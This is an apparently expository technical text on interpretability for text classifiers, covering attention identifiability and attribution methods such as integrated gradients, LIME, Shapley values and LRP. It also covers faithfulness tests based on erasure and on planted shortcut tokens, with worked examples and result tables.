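The first condition, that the head's output stays the same, amounts to at most 64 independent equations. The second, that the new weights still sum to 1, adds one more. With $n$ unknowns, at least $n - 65$ independent directions of change remain, which is at least 447 for 512 tokens. The weights must also stay non-negative, but softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. Since the head's output doesn't change, nothing later in the network changes either.

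Different attention weights can give the same output. For example, suppose each value in a head is a single number and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) both give an output of 2.

The result matters only for long texts. Below 66 tokens, the count does not guarantee that the weights can change without changing a head's output, and a short review such as "not a waste of time" usually has just one set of weights for each head's output. In *The geometry of BERT*, Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025) used 512-token inputs and heads of size 64 in a BERT-base model that classifies virus variants from RNA, which leaves at least 447 directions free. They also discuss how attention tends to make vectors more alike. If this lowers the rank of $T$, more than 447 directions are free.

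Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect. What remains is the "effective attention":

$$
a^{\perp} = a - \text{Proj}_{N}(a), \qquad N = \{\delta : \delta T = 0\}
$$

On Wikipedia text, this correction removed the peak of attention on [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak on punctuation near the top. It leads to the same conclusion about [SEP] as the vector lengths, using a different method. However, effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. In the three-token example, they are about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which is proportional to the values and no longer reflects the large weight on the second token. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that yields proper probability distributions.

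The main objection, raised in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), is that the proof treats the weights as free, although the network has to compute them from queries and keys. The paper finds that whether the weights are identifiable depends strongly on the size of the keys. With the keys fixed, a row of weights can vary only through its query, which has 64 numbers. Keeping the head's output constant imposes up to 64 equations, so there may be no way to vary the weights continuously. Training may therefore never reach most of the alternative weights, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter argued for LSTMs.

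The objection weakens the claim that BERT could just as well have had a different attention map, but it doesn't make the map a reliable measure of importance. Part of the weights the network computed may have had no effect on the head's output, and that part can be large in a long document.

### When most layers attend only locally

ModernBERT, a successor to BERT released in December 2024, accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Each position can attend to the whole text only in every third layer; in the others, it is limited to a window of about 128 tokens, half on each side. The base version has 22 layers of twelve heads, so it produces 264 attention grids for each text.

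In a local layer, the weight between two distant words is zero by design, whether or not they are relevant to each other. The [CLS] token comes first, so its row in these layers covers only about 64 tokens after it. Averaging the [CLS] rows of all layers would therefore make the opening of every long review look important. Rollout handles the windows better because it multiplies the layers' attention matrices, so a distant word can still reach [CLS] through a global layer or through several local ones.

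The last layer is global in both released sizes, so the usual [CLS] row is still available. But some ModernBERT classifiers average the final vectors of all tokens instead of using [CLS], so every row of the last layer contributes to the prediction. In the middle of a long document, the local heads also can't attend to [SEP]. If they still have unused weight, it must go to another token, possibly punctuation, so removing [CLS] and [SEP] may not clean the map.

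### Learning the map from human highlights

Mihaila leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small network, ExpNet, to turn BERT's attention weights into a score for each token, rather than choosing heads and formulas by hand. For each of the 12 heads in the last layer, ExpNet takes the weight from [CLS] to the token and the weight from the token to [CLS], which gives 24 inputs. A hidden layer of 16 units combines them into a probability that a person would mark the token as important.

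The tasks were hate speech, sentiment and grammatical acceptability. For each one, Mihaila trained ExpNet on the other two tasks and tested it on words marked by people. Only the hate-speech data came with human markings for training. For the other two datasets, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced most of the training markings. The table gives the F1 for finding the marked words:

| | Sentiment | Acceptability | Hate speech |
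|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of twelve existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

On the acceptability task, random marking beat all twelve existing methods, which suggests a problem with the comparison. Each of those methods had to mark the 15 highest-scoring words, which in a short sentence can be every word, while ExpNet could choose how many to mark. When Mihaila removed this advantage by comparing how the methods ranked words, ExpNet was best only on sentiment, and some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

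The experiment tests plausibility, as Mihaila acknowledges. ExpNet learns which attention patterns go together with human highlights, whether or not the classifier relied on the highlighted words.

Mihaila's comparison of the inputs gives a more direct reason not to treat the scores as faithful. On hate speech, a version that used only the weights from each token to [CLS] scored 0.503, better than the full ExpNet. In the last layer, those weights can't affect the prediction, except for the one from [CLS] to itself, because they only update vectors that the classifier discards. They may still correlate with what matters earlier in the network.

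Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT classified correctly. ExpNet can produce highlights for a false negative, but there is no evidence of how good those highlights are, even as predictions of what people would mark.

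## Scoring words by gradients and by deletion

An engineer who has to explain a misclassified review wants to know how its words affected the prediction, but attention weights belong to positions inside the network. Attribution methods, also called saliency methods, score the input words directly. For one prediction, they give each token a number, usually with a sign that shows whether the token raised or lowered the logit of a chosen class. Most of them work on a trained LSTM or BERT classifier without modification.

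### The argument for leaving attention aside

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that attribution methods are better suited than attention to finding the input words that mattered most to a prediction. They observe that most papers on attention as explanation have this goal, even if they don't state it. The person who needs the explanation is typically a developer, who cares more about faithfulness than plausibility. Bastings and Filippova see no good argument for using attention for that goal and user.

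Their main reason is that attribution methods usually cover the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights cover only one intermediate step, on vectors that already combine information from several words. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since those researchers could simply use the gradients. Using attention instead saves little work, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

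Bastings and Filippova accept that attention's role inside a network is worth studying, and that attention may be useful to people other than developers. They also concede that a list of separate word scores explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. Covering the whole computation ensures that a score refers to a word, but it doesn't ensure that the score is right, since several methods that do this score the same word differently.

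### Gradients

Let $f_c(x)$ be the logit of class $c$ for a text whose tokens have the embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The two cheapest scores for token $i$ are

$$
\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i
$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)$ has one entry for each dimension of the embedding. Its length, on the left, measures how strongly the logit reacts to a small change in the embedding, but has no sign. The score on the right, gradient times input, estimates how much the embedding adds to the logit. One forward and one backward pass give either score for every word in the text.

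Bastings and Filippova call the gradient a measure of sensitivity and gradient times input a measure of saliency. For example, if each word's embedding were a single number, one word might have a gradient of −2 and a value of 0.1, and another a gradient of −0.5 and a value of 3. The logit would be more sensitive to the first word, but its gradient times input would be only −0.2, compared with −1.5 for the second.

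The gradient and gradient times input can both be small for an important word when the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but at $x = 1$ the gradient is only 0.034. Gradient times input is therefore also 0.034, even though the input produced the entire output.

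### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The path starts at a baseline $b$, an input that stands for the absence of words, and leads in a straight line to the text. In practice, software divides the path into $m$ steps:

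$$
\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)
$$

In Sarpong and Commey's example, with a baseline of 0 and enough steps, the score comes to 0.993, the full change in the output.

With enough steps, the scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the text, a property called completeness:

$$
\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f_c(x) - f_c(b)
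$$

This holds because each small step along the path changes the output by the gradient times the distance moved. These changes add up to the total change, and the method assigns each part to the token whose embedding moved. Suppose the logit of "favourable" is −0.85 for a missed review and 0.4 for the baseline. The scores should add up to −1.25, and if they add up to −0.9, the engineer has used too few steps. Completeness only fixes the total, so it doesn't show that the method divided it correctly among the words.

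The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients were the only method of their kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to this claim, and gives other sets of properties that do single out the method. Such proofs may help someone choose a formula, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

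The usual weakness of integrated gradients on text is that the path from the zero vector to a word's embedding passes through points that aren't the embedding of any word. During training, the network never processed anything like the point halfway between the zero vector and "waste", so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real reviews.

### Deleting one word at a time

Leave-one-out deletion needs no gradients. The engineer removes a word, runs the classifier again and records the difference:

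$$
\text{LOO}_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without word } i)
$$

Scoring a text of $n$ words by deletion takes $n+1$ forward passes. The score is easy to interpret because it measures how the classifier's output changes when a word is deleted. If "not" has a score of +2, deleting it lowers the logit by 2.

Deletion fails to credit words that can stand in for each other, such as the two adjectives in "dull and boring". The remaining text may also be ungrammatical, as in "not a of time". Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the output may then change because the text is unlike anything in the training data, whether or not the deleted word mattered.

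### "Not good", with two correct answers

Negation shows how two exact methods can disagree. Suppose a classifier gives these logits for "favourable" when it receives all or part of the text "not good":

| Words kept | none | "not" | "good" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | −0.5 | +2.0 | −1.5 |

Deleting "not" raises the logit from −1.5 to +2.0, so the leave-one-out score of "not" is −3.5. Deleting "good" raises it to −0.5, so "good" scores −1.0 and, by this measure, counts as evidence for a negative review.

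Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players in a game, give different scores. Computing them involves starting with an empty text and adding the words one at a time, in every possible order. A word's score is the average change in output when it is added. Adding "good" first changes the logit by +2.0, and adding it after "not" changes the logit by −1.0, so its score is +0.5. For "not", the changes are −0.5 and −3.5, so its score is −2.0.

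The methods use the same model outputs but count the interaction between the words differently. Separately, the words contribute −0.5 and +2.0, which add up to +1.5. The actual logit is −1.5, so the interaction contributes −3.0. Leave-one-out adds the full −3.0 to each word's score, so its scores sum to −4.5. Shapley values add half of it to each word's score, so they sum to −1.5, the actual difference from the empty text.

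Both signs for "good" are therefore correct. The −1.0 is the right score for finding out what would happen to this text without "good", while the +0.5 is right for dividing the total among the words. Neither pair of scores shows that "not" reversed the effect of "good", which is what the engineer most needs to know here. Seeing that requires looking at the four outputs or computing a separate score for the pair.

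Gradient times input and integrated gradients differ in the same way as leave-one-out and Shapley values. The simplest smooth function with these four outputs is $-0.5a + 2g - 3ag$, where $a$ and $g$ go from 0 to 1 as "not" and "good" appear. For "not good", gradient times input gives "not" −3.5 and "good" −1.0, the same scores as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients from the empty text give −2.0 and +0.5, the same as Shapley values. In a real network the match is only approximate.

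For longer texts, the general formula for Shapley values is

$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]
$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is a set of words without word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the text contains only the words in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. If "dull" alone, "boring" alone and the two together each gave −3, the formula would assign −1.5 to each word, whereas leave-one-out would assign 0.

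Exact values take $2^n$ runs for $n$ words, about a million for 20 words, so software samples orders or subsets at random, which adds noise to the scores. The method also depends on the model's outputs for fragments such as "a of", which are even further from normal text than a review with one word missing.

### LIME

LIME approximates the classifier near one text with a linear formula. It creates many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits

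$$
\min_{\beta} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f_c(z) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_i\Big)^2
$$

In a copy $z$, $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of word $i$. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the full text, and LIME usually adds a penalty to keep the list of words short.

The choice of weights can reverse the sign of a word's LIME score. If all four versions of "not good" count equally, the best-fitting coefficients are −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", the same as the Shapley values. With a weight of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, they become −2.9 and −0.4. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores. LIME scores therefore can't be fully interpreted if the weighting isn't reported.

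KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, uses the same kind of fit with a special set of weights. The formula must match the model's output exactly for the empty and the full text. Random sampling makes both methods vary from run to run. In an informal comparison on a sentiment model, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) found KernelSHAP noticeably less stable than integrated gradients.

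### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings. The basic rule gives each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$
R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j
$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer, and $x_i w_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The method takes one forward pass and one backward pass, but the backward pass needs a separate rule for each type of layer.

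An LSTM multiplies gates by values, which this rule doesn't cover. For these products, Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017 to give all of the relevance to the value and none to the gate. In the earlier example of one number of the cell state, 0.493 was made up of 0.684 from "not", 0.009 from "a" and −0.2 from the new candidate at "waste". If the cell has a relevance of 1, these three parts get 1.39, 0.02 and −0.41. But if "waste" had lowered the forget gate from 0.9 to 0.2, clearing most of what the cell held from "not", it would get no relevance for that, because it acted through a gate.

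Dividing by a sum also inflates the shares when large contributions nearly cancel. If "waste" contributed −0.68 instead of −0.2, the cell would hold only 0.013, and the share of "not" would be more than 50 times the relevance of the cell. Software usually adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this, but this loses some relevance.

DeepLIFT, a related method, propagates differences from a baseline. It gives nearly the same scores as integrated gradients on some simple networks, but Sarpong and Commey warn that the proof of this doesn't cover attention layers or residual connections.

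Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 comparison in which LRP did better than gradient methods on text classification. The results for BERT are mixed. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, tested three versions on fine-tuned BERT-base models: "full" LRP, which covers the whole network; "partial" LRP, which covers only its last part; and TransAtt, which combines relevance with the gradients of the attention weights and multiplies the layers as in attention rollout. They deleted the highest-scoring words in steps, from 10% to 90% of the text, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Higher values in the table mean a larger fall:

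| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Full LRP | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.310 | 0.233 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.447 | 0.400 | 0.364 |
| TransAtt | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| TIS | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Full LRP did worse than plain attention on all four datasets. So tracing the output all the way back to the words doesn't guarantee better scores if the rules don't suit the architecture.

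### Contrast-CAT

The last three rows of the table are methods that work with the vectors inside the network, known as activations. AttCAT multiplies each activation by its gradient and its attention weight. TIS masks groups of tokens and measures the output. Han and colleagues suspected that activations contain much that has nothing to do with the class, and designed Contrast-CAT to subtract it:

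$$
I_R(i) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \hat{\alpha}_i^{\ell}\; \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_i^{\ell}} \cdot \big(A_i^{\ell} - R_i^{\ell}\big)
$$

$A_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of token $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{\alpha}_i^{\ell}$ is its average attention weight. $R_i^{\ell}$ comes from a reference text for which the model's probability of class $c$ is below 0.001. To explain why BERT rated "It is very slow" as negative, Han and colleagues used references such as "It is a whole lot of fun". The formula resembles gradient times input, applied in every layer with a real text as the baseline.

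The method computes one map for each of 30 references and tests each map by deleting its top words. It keeps the maps whose deletions lower the probability most and averages them. On the four datasets in the table, the fall in probability was on average 1.30 times that of the best competing method. On a second measure, based on the logarithm of the probabilities, the improvement was 2.25-fold.

Much of this gain comes from the filter, which raised Contrast-CAT's average over the four datasets from 0.556 to 0.696. Without the filter, Contrast-CAT was only slightly above TIS's average of 0.534 in the table. The filter selects maps by a deletion test, and Han and colleagues then compared the methods by deletion, so the final scores partly reflect that selection. The competing methods had no such filter, and the comparison did not include integrated gradients, LIME or Shapley values. The upper-layer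 activations also mix information from several words, so Bastings and Filippova's objection to attention still partly applies to Contrast-CAT.

### What the scores cost

For a review of 100 words, taken here as one token each, the methods need roughly the following runs of the classifier:

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward with special rules |
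| Leave-one-out | 101 forward |
| Integrated gradients, 300 steps | 300 forward, 300 backward |
| LIME | 1 forward per sample, 5,000 by default in the original text software |
| Shapley values, exact | about $10^{30}$ forward |
| Shapley values, sampled | about 100 forward per random order |
| Contrast-CAT | 1 forward, 1 backward, then 30 deletion tests |

The time doesn't rise in proportion to the number of runs, because a graphics processor handles many of them at once. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, timed several methods on short tweets. Integrated gradients with 300 steps took 0.45 seconds per tweet, about ten times as long as DeepLIFT. Above 50 steps, adding more hardly affected the results of their deletion tests, but the sum of the scores kept getting closer to the correct total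 until about 300 steps.

### Choices that change the result

The baseline matters because integrated gradients only account for the difference between the classifier's output on the text and its output on the baseline. In the smooth version of "not good", a baseline that keeps "not" and removes "good" gives "not" a score of 0 and "good" a score of −1.0. The score for "good" has changed sign again, although the text and the classifier are the same as before.

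Most software offers three neutral baselines:

- The zero vector is simple, but no token has it as an embedding.
- BERT learned to guess the word behind [MASK] in pre-training, so in "a [MASK] of time" it may partly restore "waste" from the context.
- Padding tokens fill up short texts to a common length, and the model normally ignores them. As a baseline, they occupy positions that the model does process, which it may never have encountered in training.

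Aghababaei and colleagues compared these baselines, along with the average of all embeddings, on a relative of BERT that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. They left special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP] unchanged. The choice of baseline made little difference to their deletion tests, although [MASK] was consistently the weakest. They preferred the zero vector, partly because the model's output for it was usually closest to zero, which is neutral on their scale. Results may well differ for a review classifier, so computing each candidate baseline's logit first is useful. If a supposedly neutral baseline has a logit of −3, the scores explain how the review differs from a text the classifier already rates as negative.

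Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values involve a similar choice between deleting a word and replacing it. Deleting a word shifts all later words to new positions in BERT and removes a step in an LSTM. Replacing it with a [MASK] token or a zero vector keeps the positions but makes the input unusual. If BERT's tokenizer has split a word into pieces, the engineer should remove all of them together, because any left behind may form a different word.

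Another choice is whether to keep the scores' signs. Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by absolute score in their tests, which mixes strong evidence for the output with strong evidence against it. In their displays, they zeroed any score that opposed the overall output, to avoid confusing readers. For a false negative, that would hide the evidence that supported the correct class. Their model also tended to put most of the score of a phrase like "not lazy" on "not", so they added up the scores within grammatical groups. The sums are easier to read but don't show how much each word contributed.

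The scores also depend on which class is scored and whether the output is a logit or a probability. As with gradient-weighted attention, it is usually better to explain the difference between the two classes' logits. Probabilities can hide effects when the classifier is confident, including when it is badly wrong. A deletion that raises the logit difference by 2 moves the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 if the difference was −1, but only from 0.002 to 0.018 if it was −6.

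Some methods give results that barely change with the choice of class. Han and colleagues ranked the words of each text for two classes and compared the rankings. For partial LRP, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.86 and 0.96, so its map for "favourable" would look much like its map for "unfavourable". By contrast, when integrated gradients is applied to the difference between two logits, swapping the classes reverses the sign of every word's score.

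### When the methods disagree

If attribution methods are to replace attention, it would help if they agreed on which words matter. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues tested this on a BiLSTM with attention and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They scored 500 test texts from each of five datasets with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, as Jain and Wallace had done for attention. The table shows some of the results for the two sentiment datasets:

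| Pair of methods | BiLSTM, SST | BiLSTM, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST | DistilBERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients and attention | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Across all five datasets, the average τ between attribution methods was 0.35 on the BiLSTM and 0.09 on DistilBERT. A τ of 0.09 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. On DistilBERT, the methods agreed more with attention rollout (average τ of 0.16) than with each other.

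Part of this disagreement may be noise. Mohankumar and colleagues' objection to Kendall's τ applies here too, since the experiment ranked all the words, not only the top few. LIME used only 250 samples per text, and some film reviews had up to 240 tokens, so for the longest reviews it had to estimate almost as many coefficients as it had samples. That may be why LIME and integrated gradients agreed much better on the short sentences of SST than on IMDB when the model was a BiLSTM. Noise is less likely to explain the sharp drop in agreement between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, since neither method samples at random. DistilBERT has attention layers and residual connections, so it doesn't meet the conditions under which these two methods should agree.

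Neely and colleagues conclude that low agreement can't show which method is wrong. At most one of the disagreeing methods could be right if every prediction had a single ideal ranking of words, but a ranking may capture only a small part of what the network does, in which case several different rankings can be faithful. They therefore warn against judging one method by its agreement with another, as Jain and Wallace did using gradients and leave-one-out scores. Most of the newer methods would also fail that test.

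The warning also applies when methods agree. Integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP both build on gradients or something close to them, so a high τ between them is weak support for either. Neely and colleagues consider it unlikely that methods with mostly unrelated algorithms would agree by being wrong in the same way, but they still recommend comparing as many methods as possible. The comparison is only useful if the methods use the same class, the same output and the same way of removing words. An engineer should also run each sampling method twice on the same review, because a method can't help decide between two others if its own runs disagree.

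## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

When two attribution methods highlight different words in the same misclassified review, comparing their rankings doesn't show which one describes the classifier, so the engineer has to test each explanation against the model. The quickest tests involve erasing words from ordinary reviews and need no training. Planting a token that decides the label usually takes one extra training run, but the engineer then knows which word the explanation should highlight. Checking explanations against a model with random parameters or a reworded review can also expose those that have little to do with what the model learned.

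### Erasing the highest-scoring words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two erasure scores that are now in wide use, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives a 40-word review a probability of 0.92 of being unfavourable. The engineer takes the four words with the highest attribution scores as the explanation $r$. With $p_c$ for the probability of the predicted class, the two scores are

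$$
\text{comprehensiveness} = p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_c(x) - p_c(r)
$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the review without the four words, and $p_c(r)$ is the output for those four words alone. If the probability falls to 0.40 without them, comprehensiveness is 0.52. If the four words alone give 0.88, sufficiency is 0.04. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the words are sufficient.

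The two scores can separate cases that a single deletion test would mix up. In "dull and boring", an explanation that names only "dull" has low comprehensiveness because "boring" is still there, but its sufficiency score is also low because "dull" alone is enough for the verdict. If comprehensiveness is low but sufficiency is high, meaning that the prediction changes little when the words are removed and a lot when only they remain, the method has probably picked the wrong words.

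Both scores depend on how many words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues first set this to the average number of words that people had marked in each dataset. They then averaged the scores over five cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens) and called the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If the probability in the example falls by 0.12, 0.24, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.62 at these cut-offs, the AOPC is 0.35. The sum is divided by six because the formula also includes the untouched review, with a fall of zero. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) instead averages over ten cut-offs from 10% to 100% and counts only tokens with positive scores. Scores from papers that use different cut-offs are therefore not comparable.

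An AOPC of 0.35 means little until the engineer knows what random deletion would do to the same classifier. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words at random ten times and averaged the results. On most of their datasets, the classifier was BERT with an LSTM and an attention layer on top. The table shows film reviews and e-SNLI, in which the classifier judges how two short sentences relate:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | Sufficiency, e-SNLI |
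|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven ERASER datasets, and LIME had the highest on six. On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than random words did.

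This test favors LIME, because LIME also computes its scores by deleting words and recording the model's output. A high score on the test shows that LIME predicts the effects of deletion well, but other tests of faithfulness may rank the methods differently.

### Text with holes

After erasure, the output may change just because the remaining text is unlike the training data, a weakness that erasure scores share with leave-one-out deletion. Random deletion breaks phrases too, so comparing with it removes part of the problem, but losing a noun still usually damages a sentence more than losing "very".

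Sufficiency requires even stranger inputs. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, so at the 1% cut-off the classifier receives about eight disconnected tokens. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about long passages, LIME's sufficiency was −0.154, meaning the classifier was more confident about the fragments than about the full text. The deleted words may have counted against the prediction, or the network's outputs on fragments may be erratic, and the score would be the same either way.

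One remedy is to retrain the classifier on erased text. DeYoung and colleagues mention ROAR, an earlier method of this kind:

1. Score the words of every training and test text with the attribution method.
2. Erase the top 10%, for example, from all of them.
3. Train a new classifier on the erased texts and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the fall in accuracy with that from random erasure.

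The new classifier is trained on texts with words erased, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. But, like the LSTMs retrained with equal attention weights, it can learn to compensate, in this case by using words that the original ignored. The gaps can also reveal the label. If a method erases adjectives from unfavourable reviews and verbs from favourable ones, the new classifier can learn to predict the label from what is missing. Retraining therefore measures which words can be removed while leaving enough information to learn the task, rather than which words the original model relied on.

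Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose erasing only part of each token's vector. They object mainly that ordinary erasure treats all the selected tokens alike, whether their scores are high or only just above the cut-off. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number in a token's vector with probability $1 - a_i$, where $a_i$ is the token's score between 0 and 1. If "waste" scores 0.8, about 154 of its 768 numbers remain, while a word with a score of 0.1 keeps about 691. Soft sufficiency instead keeps each number with probability $a_i$.

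Zhao and Aletras report that, across several tasks and attribution methods, the soft scores favoured the more faithful explanations more consistently than the hard scores did. Soft erasure also needs no cut-off. However, the input is still unnatural, since a vector with most of its numbers set to zero isn't the embedding of any word. The result also depends on how the software scales the attribution scores to between 0 and 1.

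### Comparing scores between models

An engineer may want to know whether the explanations of a BERT classifier are more faithful than those of an LSTM. Raw erasure scores can't answer this, because some classifiers lose a lot of probability whichever words are missing and others lose little. A simple correction divides by the change that occurs when no words are left, as *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) does for comprehensiveness:

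$$
\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus r)}{p_c(x) - p_c(\text{empty text})}
$$

In the example, if the empty text gives 0.30, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.52 / 0.62, or 0.84. Rescaling sufficiency in the same way gives 1 − 0.04 / 0.62, or 0.94, and higher is then better for both. Normalised comprehensiveness can exceed 1. If the empty text gives 0.50, it is 1.24, because the review without its four top words leans toward "favourable" more than the empty text does.

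*Normalized AOPC* (2024) proposes normalisation to fix misleading faithfulness scores. One way to normalise the AOPC is to find the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words would give for the same classifier and text, and report where the method's score falls between them. Suppose a BERT classifier has an AOPC of 0.41 in a possible range from 0.05 to 0.55, and an LSTM has 0.17 in a range from 0.02 to 0.22. The raw scores make BERT's explanations look more than twice as good, but the normalised values are 0.72 for BERT and 0.75 for the LSTM. Even a 20-word text has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, which is too many to check, so software can only search for values near the two limits.

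These corrections don't change which method is best on a single text, since they rescale every method's score by the same amount. They matter for comparisons between models and for averages over many texts, where texts with large swings would otherwise count more.

### Planting a shortcut

Erasure scores have no known right answer to compare with. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created a known answer by training classifiers to rely on tokens they had inserted. Their concern was debugging, where an engineer suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut and wants to know if a heat map would reveal it. In one example, a BERT sentiment model processed a sentence containing "eastwood". Gradient length ranked this word highest in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in between.

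They tested three rules, using special tokens that didn't occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** one token always means label 0 and another always means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens decide the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The last two imitate real shortcuts that span several words. Earlier researchers had found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" in that phrase indicates a low rating only when read together with "out of 10".

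For each rule, Bastings and colleagues sampled texts from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and labelled each text according to the rule. Adding these texts made the training set 20% larger. For the two rules with several tokens, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a single token would not look unusual or reveal the label.

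They then checked that the networks had learned the rule. The classifiers trained with the rule were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts where only the planted tokens determined the label. Classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in them indicated the label. Average accuracy on unmodified test texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

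The researchers could now ask how often a method gave the planted tokens its highest scores. The table shows the share of planted tokens among the top-scoring ones on IMDB, where reviews average about 200 tokens. It counts the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others:

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
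| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

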